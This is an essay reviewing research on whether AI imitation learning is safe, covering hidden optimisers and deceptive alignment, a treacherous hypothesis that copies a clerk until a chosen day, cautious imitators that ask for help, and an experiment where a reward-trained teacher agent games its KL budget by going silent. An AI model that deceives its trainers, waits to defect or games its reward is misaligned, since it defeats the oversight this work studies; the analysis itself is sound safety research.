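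A commenter on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* proposed checking the imitator with a *discriminator*, a second system built to distinguish it from the human. If the human could seize her laboratory by force but never does, even a fairly simple discriminator could detect the imitator trying to. Detecting subtler plans might require examining the imitator's internal workings, and the commenter hoped that spotting a bad plan there would be no harder than devising one. Krueger, who was writing about systems that people might build in the coming decades, doubted that anybody would have such an ideal discriminator in time.

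### Planners inside the predictor

Three of the six arguments start from the observation that a good predictor may need to make decisions or plans. Yudkowsky's version from 2008, which Cohen and Hutter call the Attention Director Argument, concerns how the predictor chooses what to consider. To predict Joan's answer to an angry customer, it should perhaps examine the customer's contract before his grammar. Whatever makes such choices is pursuing the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to reach for an agent that first takes control of humanity and its resources. On this argument, the part of the predictor that directs its attention would infer this and act on it.

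Cohen and Hutter first point out that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, for which taking over the world is less obviously useful. Their main reply is that the attention director could plan a takeover only if it believed that its choices affected the outside world. All its experience fits the simpler belief that a choice affects only the calculation in progress, which ends when the prediction comes out. Because engineers design computers so that calculations have no other effects, the attention director is very unlikely to come across contrary evidence by accident.

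One objection is that a predictor of people has to know a lot about the Earth, which includes the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that this knowledge would cover only the choices the attention director actually makes. To plan, the attention director must also consider choices it never makes, which requires an extra rule linking each possible choice to the state of one particular machine. The rule makes the belief more complicated, and nothing in the attention director's past supports it.

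The reply works well if the goal ends with each prediction. Suppose instead that Joan's assistant keeps learning while it sends mail, and that the process inside it has the goal of being accurate over the whole correspondence. It could then benefit from provoking the same complaint every morning, because Joan has a standard answer to it. The letters that followed its earlier replies would also be evidence that its choices affect the outside world. Cohen and Hutter could say that training scores each prediction separately and so gives no advantage to a process with longer-term goals. Krueger, in the comments on his post, thought this intuition had some validity but might create false confidence. He wrote that, depending on the task and training details, a system could still end up behaving as if it wanted to influence the world.

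Yudkowsky's Rational Subroutine Argument comes from a January 2023 Twitter post. He made the seemingly undeniable point that anything able to simulate a person doing mathematics or *means–end reasoning* (working out how to get what one wants) contains the ability to do these things. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the reasoning part then finds that controlling people is the best way to reach its ends, so it controls them.

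They object that the predictor needs human means–end reasoning, which is a bit lazy and mostly sensible, rather than the kind that would use every resource in reach. More basically, they object that working out a plan does not carry it out. Suppose that, to guess Joan's next sentence, the predictor works out how she would recover a debt. The result is a list of steps in the computer's memory. Nobody telephones the debtor or instructs a lawyer, and the assistant sends only the sentence that Joan would probably write.

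This seems decisive against the step from reasoning to takeover, but it does not affect Yudkowsky's claim in January 2023, which was only that the ability must be there. An ability to plan could still become dangerous if developers later used the imitator for something other than imitation. Cohen and colleagues consider such a case in their 2025 work on agents held close to an imitator, where a reward partly controls the agent's behavior.

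The Deceptive Alignment Argument, based on an idea Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2019, adds a motive. After each prediction, training slightly adjusts a neural network's many parameters to make the human's actual reply more probable. Suppose that a hidden optimiser arises in the network. It believes that it is part of a program on a computer on Earth, that its outputs now affect how training will change it, and that its outputs after deployment will affect the world. It therefore imitates Joan well during training to keep its parameters and its goal the same, then does what it likes after deployment. This is hypothesis D with the launch date as T.

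Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deception might occur, and that their examples concern agents that learn from reward. They then give two arguments against applying the idea to imitators. They say the beliefs needed for such deception would not arise naturally. Training selects a process because it helps with the current prediction, so the process doesn't need to believe in a world that continues after its parameters next change, or to identify itself with a particular program. Existing planning programs work without any beliefs about what they are.

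Their other argument is that training would gradually remove the hidden optimiser. Some part of the network must work out what Joan would do. During training, the hidden optimiser only approves that part's answer every time, which Cohen and Hutter say a rock could do. The network would be simpler, and probably more accurate, if the optimiser's parameters did something useful instead. The optimiser also can't prevent its removal, because it can only approve the answer or not, and this gives it almost no influence over how training changes a large number of parameters.

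Cohen and Hutter expect much the same result if one set of parameters both imitates Joan and decides whether to imitate her. As an analogy, they describe a network that has learned to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If it is then trained only on pictures, it will gradually lose the ability to name artists. They acknowledge that their argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

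Their reasoning is strong against an optimiser that decides at every training step whether to cooperate, but less strong against a dormant switch. In many networks, a unit's output is exactly zero until its input passes some threshold. If a unit stays at zero for all of Joan's ordinary mail and turns on only when a letter mentions bankruptcy, training on the ordinary letters will not change the parameters that feed it. Some training methods shrink all parameters slightly at each step, which would slowly erode the switch, but others do not. But because the switch does not affect the network's output on ordinary letters, it is also hard to see why training would have built one for betrayal, except as a by-product of something useful.

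The more serious difficulty is that a hidden optimiser might itself be useful. If the network predicts Joan by planning, as a con artist plans what an honest student would say, there may be no separate part that predicts what Joan would do, and so no idle optimiser for training to remove. Cohen and Hutter assume there is a separate imitating part, even if it overlaps with the optimiser, so their argument is weakest if the network imitates by planning.

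### When predicting a person is harder than being one

That possibility depends on how much ability good prediction requires. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting what a person writes can require more ability than the person has. ("GPT" is OpenAI's name for its text predictors.) In one of his examples, each line of a list gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Joan could easily write the line "2,021,027, 1,009, 2,003" by choosing the two primes and multiplying them. A predictor that has seen only 2,021,027 must factorise it to predict the rest, and no practical method is known for doing this on ordinary computers when the primes have hundreds of digits. Much of the text on the internet poses a milder version of this problem. For example, the results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which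 the scientists themselves might not have been able to predict.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about mistakes. An actress who can predict and reproduce Joan's exact errors need not be as careless as Joan. He also imagines someone making up nonsense words, and a mind that knows her well enough to give a 20% probability to her next word being "mongo". If she says it, the logarithmic penalty usually applied to predictors is about 1.6 for this mind, compared with about 13.8 for a predictor that gave equal probability to a million possible words. Training therefore keeps rewarding a better understanding of her long after the predictor could pass for a person who makes up words. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a system that learned this task thought the way humans do.

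A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that human brains also predict, for example what light will reach the retina. Doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, the commenter argued, so comparing the two tasks is meaningless without saying how well each must be done. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the idea that systems trained on human text can't acquire abilities humans lack. He is right about that, and it is enough to cast doubt on the simple safety argument. Two systems can give Joan's probable replies to ordinary mail while working very differently inside, and one of them may be nothing like Joan.

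It doesn't follow that a real predictor will become that capable, or that its extra ability will be dangerous. Another commenter argued that text manipulating people into handing over control of the world would be a prediction error, since none of the people being predicted would write it. Someone replied that this assumes training has produced a system that aims at prediction, which is the same question the argument about hidden optimisers ended on.

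The same question underlies the last of the six arguments, the Character Destiny Argument. Cohen and Hutter find it in a story that Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, published in 2022. In it, an imitator of human writing comes to believe that its recent output is part of the origin story of a superintelligent machine. The imitator continues that origin story as it expects it to go, and the machine in it takes over the world. Branwen thought this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

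Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has little reason to believe this unless somebody prompts it with such a story. Even then, it is imitating a human author, and human authors do not know how to take over the world. An author can write that the machine "seized the power grid", but typing that into a document connected to the internet would not give anyone control of the grid. This argument is convincing as long as the imitator writes only what the author could have written. If people let it operate real tools, it might still do the kind of harm an ordinary person could do while playing a villain. To do more, it would need to use abilities the author lacks, and a faithful imitator would have no reason to use them.

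Wyeth accepts that prediction can be harder than simulation, and that a very capable hidden optimiser might result. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* he adds that it is unclear whether such an optimiser would have long-term aims beyond prediction. His main reply, which is also the reasoning behind his plan to record brain activity, is that the gap between predicting and simulating a person closes as the person's choices become nearly deterministic given the inputs. A simulation needs a million runs on average to produce a one-in-a-million reply, but only about 1.1 to produce a reply with probability 0.9. When the predictor knows enough to make the person's replies that predictable, simulating the person is about as good as any other way of predicting them. Wyeth hopes that training would then settle on a simulation, with no hidden optimiser.

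The list of primes shows that predictability is not quite sufficient. The product on the page determines the two primes, apart from their order, but the predictor still has to factorise it to find them. Joan avoided this problem because she started from the primes. The inputs must therefore include whatever she worked from, in a form that lets the predictor follow her reasoning forwards. A detailed recording of her brain after she had chosen the primes might do this, but a recording from a minute earlier might not, and Wyeth wants to use older recordings as training continues. He could reasonably answer that designers can keep such puzzles out of the training data, but they would still have to watch for less obvious cases where the predictor receives the result of Joan's thinking before the thoughts that led to it.

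### Small errors among many copies

An imitator can amplify its own errors on its own. In 2023, one of Yudkowsky's commenters described what happened when ChatGPT analysed a chess game. It would write that a queen had been captured when it had not, then continue as if it had. Chess books do not contain such mistakes, so the text became less and less like the model's training data, until the moves made no sense. The commenter found this comforting, because a system that needs people to correct it cannot improve itself alone on a server by doing a thousand years of science in a week. Another commenter doubted that the correction had to come from people, since contact with the outside world might also work. The errors in this example made the system incompetent, which is much less dangerous than having a hidden purpose.

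Errors could matter more in Christiano's plans, which combine the work of a great many imitations. Yudkowsky, whose critique of those plans MIRI published, accepts that an exact imitation of a human would be exactly as well aligned as the human. He does not accept this for a system that learns to maximise a human's approval. An inexact imitation falls somewhere between the two, and one that is harmless alone may not be harmless when combined with many others. Suppose each copy of Joan adds 5% to a cost estimate before passing it up to the next level. After ten levels the estimate is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times the true cost. Independent errors in both directions would largely cancel, but copies made by the same process are likely to have the same bias.

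Rare faults also occur many times in a large enough group. In a tree of 1.1 billion copies, a fault that appears in one copy in a million appears in about 1,100 of them. Other copies can check the work if the fault only causes arithmetic errors. But if each faulty copy contains a hidden optimiser with the same goal, the tree's designers have to worry about what those copies could do by sending messages to the rest.

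In a remark quoted in the discussion of Krueger's post, Christiano suggests imitating only a small part of what people do. He is relatively optimistic that a machine could learn enough from humans to stay aligned on any kind of question, provided that the tree keeps breaking questions down until the pieces are very simple. The copy of Joan who multiplies 3 by 5,019 and adds two zeros does not plan anything, so imitating her at that job provides little basis for Krueger's unlimited planner to develop. Testers could also check such simple work much more thoroughly than five years of correspondence. But the approach then depends entirely on whether people can divide hard questions into simple pieces, which is doubtful for questions like the bankruptcy letter.

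In a later stage of Christiano's method, developers train a faster system to imitate the whole tree. That system has to reproduce long, complicated reasoning, so the commenter who quoted Christiano pointed out that Krueger's worry returns here. Christiano proposes that the tree inspect the new system's internal workings during training and steer it away from anything harmful. Defenders add that each new system would be only slightly more capable than its overseers, so the overseers would never have to control something far cleverer than themselves. Sceptics reply that even the first and least capable system would need a learning method powerful enough to produce hidden optimisers. If so, people would need to be able to recognise a hidden optimiser inside a network before they had any trustworthy copies to help.

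## A safety theorem for an imitator that asks when it is unsure

If Joan's assistant passes a letter to her whenever it is unsure what she would do, the photocopier company may not need to recognise a bad plan inside the assistant. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that works this way. They prove that it asks the demonstrator less and less often, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge.

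### How mistakes compound

Suppose the assistant gets 1% of its replies wrong. The chance that it writes a hundred replies without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a mistake doesn't change the letters that follow, the assistant makes one mistake on average. But if it promises a refund that Joan would have refused, the customer's next letters will be about that refund, and Joan's old mail contains nothing like them. If the error rate rose to 20% after the first mistake, the assistant would get about eight of the hundred replies wrong on average.

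One remedy is to train the learner on the situations its own mistakes produce. In a method called DAgger, the assistant writes the replies, Joan notes what she would have written at each point, and the company retrains the assistant on her answers. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, DAgger's improved error bounds depend on whether the learner can do well in the situations it reaches, and they don't guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

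Earlier theorems about imitation also assume that the learner can restart repeatedly in an identical copy of its environment. That assumption suits a driving program that gets a new car after every crash, but not Joan's assistant, which can't start over with a customer it has offended. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for an imitator that gets only one run and learns as it goes.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

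Their imitator starts with a list of policies that might be Joan's, each with a prior weight. At every step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights using the replies that Joan has written herself, and ignores its own.
2. It ranks the policies by weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. These are the plausible policies.
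3. It gives each possible reply the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it.
4. If the plausible policies disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. The imitator asks Joan with the probability left over, and her reply goes to the customer.

The imitator ignores its own replies because it would otherwise treat its guesses as evidence about Joan.

Suppose a customer asks to end his lease early, and two policies are plausible:

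| | Agree | Refuse | Ask Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Second policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the first policy is the true one, Joan agrees nine times out of ten when the imitator asks her. Customers are therefore refused with probability 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14, compared with 0.1 if Joan had acted alone.

Her answers also help distinguish the two policies. Each time she agrees, the odds of the first policy over the second rise by a factor of 1.8, and each time she refuses, they fall by a factor of 5. After ten answers in the expected proportions, nine agreements and one refusal, the odds are about 40 to 1. After twenty, they are nearly 1,600 to 1. If α is 0.001, the second policy then drops out, and the imitator agrees with probability 0.9, refuses with probability 0.1 and stops asking about such requests. Twenty answers take about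 fifty requests at this rate of asking. With many policies on the list, the imitator gradually asks less often as they drop out one by one.

Policies that agree about ordinary mail can stay on the list together for years without causing any questions. When a letter arrives on which they differ, such as the one about the bankruptcy, the imitator asks Joan. This protects well against a hypothesis that copies Joan until a chosen day and then sends the customer list to a rival. On that day, the true policy gives almost no probability to sending the list, so the imitator also gives it almost none and asks Joan. This works even if the treacherous hypothesis has a billion times as much weight as the true one, provided α is small enough to keep the true one on the list.

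This protection takes some of Joan's time. If the list includes a separate treacherous hypothesis for each of 4,096 days, the imitator has a reason to ask her something on each of those days. Joan used to answer forty letters a day, so one unnecessary question a day for eleven years is tolerable, but the list could include far more than one such hypothesis for each day.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method in a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, she decides whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and photogenic food. She makes each choice with a fixed probability that depends on the client, and a client leaves after seeing strong evidence that somebody is using the wrong probabilities. The imitator considered about half a million policies, with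 α at 10⁻¹⁴. In twenty runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the demonstrator about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so it asked about 4% of the time when it had a decision to make. The test was easy because the true policy was among those the imitator considered and the clients' tastes never changed.

### The bound on asking

Write θₜ for the probability that the imitator asks at step t, |A| for the number of possible actions, and w for the prior weight of Joan's true policy. The theorem on asking is

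E[ θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … ] ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Since the sum runs over infinitely many steps and its average is finite, θ has to become small. The imitator might never stop asking altogether. For example, θₜ could fall as 1/√t, which makes the sum of the cubes finite. After a million letters, the imitator would then be asking about one letter in a thousand and would have asked about 2,000 questions in all.

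The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian learner with the truth on its list can make only a limited total error, because every error shifts weight towards the truth. Cohen and colleagues first prove this for the weighted average of the highest-ranked policies, then use α to extend it to each plausible policy. If every plausible policy is close to the truth, they are all close to one another, which leaves little probability for asking. This limits the total of θ² over the steps at which Joan answers. Since she answers with probability θ, the total of θ × θ², or θ³, is limited over all steps.

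The bound is extremely loose. In the example with two policies, |A| is 2, α is 0.001 and w is ½, so s is 1.2 × 10¹¹, although about twenty questions were enough. At forty letters a day, that bound would allow the imitator to ask about every letter for millions of years. For the travel agency, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the policies start with equal weight. The theorem establishes that asking declines eventually, but it doesn't explain why the imitator needed so few questions in the simulation. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and w disappointing and do not know whether anyone can improve it.

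### The bound on unlikely events

The safety guarantee applies only while Joan's true policy stays among the plausible ones. Let E now stand for the event that it always does. Then

P(E) ≥ 1 − α/w

A gambler who plays only fair games has at most a one-in-500 chance of ever multiplying her money by 500. Similar reasoning applies here to one divided by the true policy's current weight, a quantity that never rises on average. With α at 0.001 and w at ½, the chance that the true policy ever drops out is at most 0.2%.

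Let B be some bad event in the first t steps, such as the loss of the customer list, and let p be its probability with Joan writing every reply. With the imitator in charge, Cohen and colleagues prove that

P(B and E) ≤ t²s / [ ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3)) ]³

As p approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches zero too, though only about as fast as 1/(ln 1/p)³.

The proof rests on a simple inequality. While the true policy is plausible, the imitator never gives an action more probability than Joan would, because it uses the lowest plausible value. It also lets Joan choose with probability θ. So the total probability of an action a satisfies

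P(a) ≤ (1 + θ) × P(a if Joan were writing)

In the lease example, the probability of a refusal rose by exactly this factor, from 0.1 to 1.4 × 0.1. Over a whole course of events the factors multiply, and they get closer to 1 as θ declines. The final bound is weak because the theorem on asking holds only on average, so the proof must allow for a rare bad event in which the imitator keeps asking for much longer than usual.

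With the two-policy values and fifty replies, the theorem guarantees a probability below 1% only if p has about 135,000 zeros after the decimal point. It therefore gives no useful limit on the probability of something Joan would do once in a million exchanges.

The inequality is much more useful by itself if the danger lies in a single reply. Suppose that in every situation, Joan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of sending out the customer list in her next reply. Since θ is never more than 1, the assistant's chance is at most two in a million per reply, or one in 10,000 over fifty replies. Adding the 0.2% chance that the true policy drops out gives about one in 500. Lowering α to 5 × 10⁻⁷ cuts the total to roughly one in 10,000, but takes about forty answers from Joan instead of twenty in the two-policy example. By comparison, an ordinary error rate of one in a thousand left open a chance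 of one in twenty. The improvement depends on the stronger condition that Joan is reliable in every situation, including those the imitator's earlier replies have led customers into.

"Safe" here means safe compared with the demonstrator, so the theorem doesn't protect against Joan's own faults. The imitator should do nothing that Joan would practically never do, but it may omit some rare things that she would have done, including good ones.

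### What the theorems assume

The results depend on the following assumptions:

- Joan's true policy is on the imitator's list, a condition called *realisability*.
- The imitator can do the calculations, however long they take.
- Joan is available whenever it asks.
- The customers treat a reply in the same way whoever wrote it, and Joan's own replies do not depend on which earlier replies were hers. Cohen and colleagues call this *fairness*, and only the results about courses of events need it.
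- The designers set α well below w.

The last of these is hard because nobody knows w. If it takes a million bits to describe Joan, and weights halve with each bit, then w starts at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ and α has to be even smaller. Cohen and colleagues suggest having Joan write everything for a long period first, so that the weight of the true policy rises before the imitator takes over. This works if most of the wrong policies soon make bad predictions, but it doesn't help with policies that match her ordinary mail and go wrong only in unusual cases.

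Cohen and colleagues consider realisability unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model of a person will never match her exactly. They think it plausible that a good approximation would be enough, provided it also makes the bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved this. One difficulty is keeping the approximation on the list of policies. If a worse policy gives Joan's ordinary replies 1% more probability on average than the approximation does, it will be ahead by a factor of more than 400 million after 2,000 of her answers. The approximation could by then have dropped off the list, even though it would have been right about the customer list.

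The need for Joan's help is easier to relax. In experiments that Cohen and colleagues cite, Hoque and others had the learner ask several questions in a row instead of one at a time. The learner asked more questions in total but interrupted the demonstrator less often. A photocopier company can let a letter wait overnight, but a car approaching a junction needs an answer immediately. Delay can also make the setting unfair in the technical sense, because a customer may notice that some replies take a second and others an hour.

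The assumption of unlimited computation matters most for anyone who wants to build the system. Restricting the list to programs that run in a limited time makes the method computable in principle, but there are about 10³⁰ possible programs just 100 bits long. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) avoid the Bayesian calculation. Their agent asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of asking both go to zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

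Plaut and colleagues need a measure of similarity under which lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. A polite fraudster's letter may look very similar to an honest customer's, so their guarantee depends heavily on the choice of measure. It also weakens quickly as situations become more varied. If situations can differ in n independent ways, the bound on the shortfall per step shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. With n = 10, halving the bound takes about four million (2²²) times as many steps.

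Engineers usually replace the long list of policies with an *ensemble*, a handful of networks trained on the same task. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a system in which a robot asks for help when the networks disagree or when it estimates that it has little chance of finishing the task. Its success depends on the accuracy of both estimates. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports a failure of this kind in a driving simulator, where learners that asked when their uncertainty passed a fixed threshold consulted the expert too rarely in situations that called for sudden braking or a sharp turn. The same could happen at Joan's company if all five of its networks had learned that she says yes to polite requests. They would then agree about the polite fraudster, and the assistant would not ask.

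Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an algorithm that can run on existing models. In each round, it picks one of k models at random, draws an output from it, and accepts that output with a probability that depends on how likely the other models were to produce it. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it *abstains*, giving no output. The designers also choose a number s, and the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the safest s models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

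With the two policies in the lease example and s = 1, one round is the same as Cohen and colleagues' rule. It agrees with probability 0.5, refuses with probability 0.1 and abstains with probability 0.4. Three rounds cut the chance of abstaining to 0.4³, or 6.4%, but triple the limit on risk. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, and the algorithm does not learn from its abstentions. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and the algorithm would then abstain most of the time.

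### Keeping a reward-seeking agent close to an imitator

An imitator of Joan is only about as capable as Joan, so a company might prefer an agent that seeks some reward while staying close to what she would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which Cohen and colleagues presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, examines the standard way of keeping it close. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) The designers limit the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent and a *base policy* that predicts Joan, and the agent seeks as much reward as it can get within that limit. If the agent is certain to do something to which the base policy gives probability q, this adds ln(1/q) units, called nats, to the divergence. An action with one chance in a million adds about 14 nats, and an action with probability zero adds infinitely many.

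This works if the base policy is Joan herself, because any action she would never take remains impossible. But if the base policy is a learned predictor, the agent might be close to the predictor, and the predictor close to Joan, without the agent being close to Joan. Suppose Joan would never send out the customer list, but the predictor gives that action a one-in-a-million chance because it cannot rule it out. An agent that sends the list with the same probability is at distance zero from the predictor and at infinite distance from Joan.

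The main theorem shows how an agent could exploit the predictor's doubts. Take any hypothesis about Joan and modify it to read "behave like this until event X happens, then get as much reward as possible". Like the hypothesis that waits for a chosen day, the modified one fits all the data from before X as well as the original does, so only its extra length counts against it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, when X happens, there is a policy with almost the highest possible reward whose cost in bits is at most about

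K(reward) + K(X) + K(target) + d

Here K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, the target is a number that sets how much reward the policy aims for, and d is a small constant. If the total is 20 bits, about 14 nats are enough for the agent to switch to pursuing reward.

An assistant that drew its replies from the predictor would act on a 20-bit hypothesis about once in a million times, but a reward-seeking agent can choose to act on it every time, and the switch draws on its budget only once. The agent can also save its whole budget by imitating Joan until X happens.

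More data hardly helps, because the formula does not depend on how much mail the predictor has seen. As mail arrives, some simple events stop being new, so the next new event takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, because simple new events keep occurring, such as the arrival of the billionth letter. Cohen and colleagues also show that a different common measure, *total variation distance*, would be worse even if the base policy imitated Joan perfectly. A 1% limit on that distance would let an agent send out the list 1% of the time, although Joan never would.

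### The teacher who stopped talking

The theorem concerns an ideal learner that nobody can run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a language model. They used Mixtral, an openly available model, in its purely predictive form. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reward wrote the teacher's. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. Mixtral was also the base policy for the teacher. Each conversation had 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

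With 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student usually was too, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the conversation. Most of the nats they used went into the first few turns, since Mixtral readily continued a pattern of silence. With 10 nats, the agents shifted toward the same behavior but could not sustain it as consistently.

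Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts without being told the theory. It chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 84.7%, and it chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without raising the divergence budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agents were silent more often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Designers should therefore watch the total divergence, not the average per token.

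A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base policy would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from the base policy. This is probably right, but nobody checked the text, which may include damaged transcripts and blank templates.

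The experiment supports part of the theoretical argument by showing that an agent can steer a predictor into a simple pattern for a small initial penalty, then stay there with little further penalty. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that policies with almost the highest possible reward are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The agent also did nothing dangerous. The more alarming case, in which an agent waits for a new event and then takes control of its own reward, would require a far more capable planner than the experiment used and a predictor that gives weight to a wider range of hypotheses.

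### Building the constraint on an imitator that asks

Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from 2022 as the base policy. In the lease example, a Bayesian with equal weights on the two policies would predict a refusal with probability 0.3, so the penalty for an agent that always refused would be ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. If the first policy is the true one, that agent is 2.3 nats away from Joan. The cautious imitator assigns a refusal a probability of only 0.1, so the penalty under it is the full 2.3 nats.

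In general, while the true policy is plausible, the cautious imitator gives no action more probability than Joan does. Every departure from the imitator therefore uses at least as much of the budget as it would if Joan were the base policy, so any agent within budget for the imitator is also within budget for Joan. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

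Sometimes no action fits the budget. If the plausible policies disagree completely about the bankruptcy letter, the cautious imitator gives every reply zero probability, and the agent has to stop or ask Joan. The agent might also miss good plans that are unlike anything she would do. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow somewhat better than human performance, but not the best a machine could achieve.

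They could not test the remedy, because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator with a reasonable amount of computation. They suggest that an ensemble might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities for what the demonstrator would do.

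## How closely present AI systems imitate people

Language models are the closest thing to a human imitator that anyone has built. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, most of which people wrote. Developers then train the network further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results whether or not a person would have produced them.

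The second stage can undo some of the imitation learned in the first. Suppose a customer who asks to pay late leaves a good rating 90% of the time if Joan's assistant agrees and 40% of the time if it refuses. If the assistant agrees with probability p, it earns a good rating with probability 0.4 + 0.5p, which is highest when it always agrees (p = 1). Prediction alone would have left p at 0.7, because Joan agrees 70% of the time. In a more drastic example from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, a program learns Pac-Man from players who are all kind to the ghosts, then practises with the score as its reward and soon stops being kind. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from the version trained only to predict, but the teacher who stopped talking was within that kind of limit.

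Reinforcement learning need not destroy the ability to imitate, however, and a prompt can still call on it.

### Passing for a stranger

In Alan Turing's original test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. Some of the models received a *persona prompt*, an instruction to write like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Others received only an instruction to pass for human in a Turing test and some background about the game and recent news. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for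 the person.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations and 205 Prolific workers. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

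An exact imitator would win half its games against every possible interrogator. GPT-4.5 won 73% overall, so it differs from people in a way that an interrogator could use. Anyone who knew the figure could choose the party that seemed less human as the person and be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this could count as failing a test of indistinguishability, but answer that people also vary in how human they seem, so a machine can seem more human than most people. That is a fair defence of the model's social skill, but a strict human imitator has to match the person's behaviour, including whatever makes her seem less human than a chatbot.

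The test measures how well a conversation fits the interrogator's idea of a person. Some interrogators took ELIZA for human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as people do, rather than by showing how much they knew. He adds that they may be less good at working out for themselves how to seem human. That fits the large effect of the persona prompt, which essentially told the models what character to play.

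Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or used a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions. Jones and Bergen don't know whether these methods work or whether skilled interrogators happened to choose them. If they do work, it may be because a model's training is less of a guide outside ordinary conversation. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus slang and lunch spots. Joan's colleagues would have much more to ask about, and no model in these experiments had to pass for a particular person.

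### One person and the average person

A model can match a group's average behavior exactly without resembling anyone in the group. Suppose half the clerks in Joan's trade agree to late payment 90% of the time and the other half agree 10% of the time. A model that agrees half the time matches the clerks' overall rate. Nobody could distinguish it from a randomly chosen clerk after one decision, but they usually could after ten. A real clerk gives the same answer to at least eight of ten requests about 93% of the time, while the model does so about 11% of the time.

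A *digital twin* is a model meant to answer as one particular person would, usually after being given that person's earlier answers. Scoring a twin by how often its answers match the person's can favor a less faithful twin. Suppose Joan agrees to each request with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A perfect imitator matches her answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while a twin that always agrees matches it 70% of the time. Testers therefore need to know how often Joan would match her own answers if she considered the same requests again a few weeks later. They should also check the probabilities the twin assigns to each answer. A logarithmic penalty does this, and it becomes infinite for the twin that always agrees the first time Joan refuses a request.

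Passing such a test would show only that the twin answers familiar questions as Joan does. Before trusting it with her mailbox, a company would also need to see what it does over a long exchange, when each answer affects the next letter.

### Predicting a choice and making one

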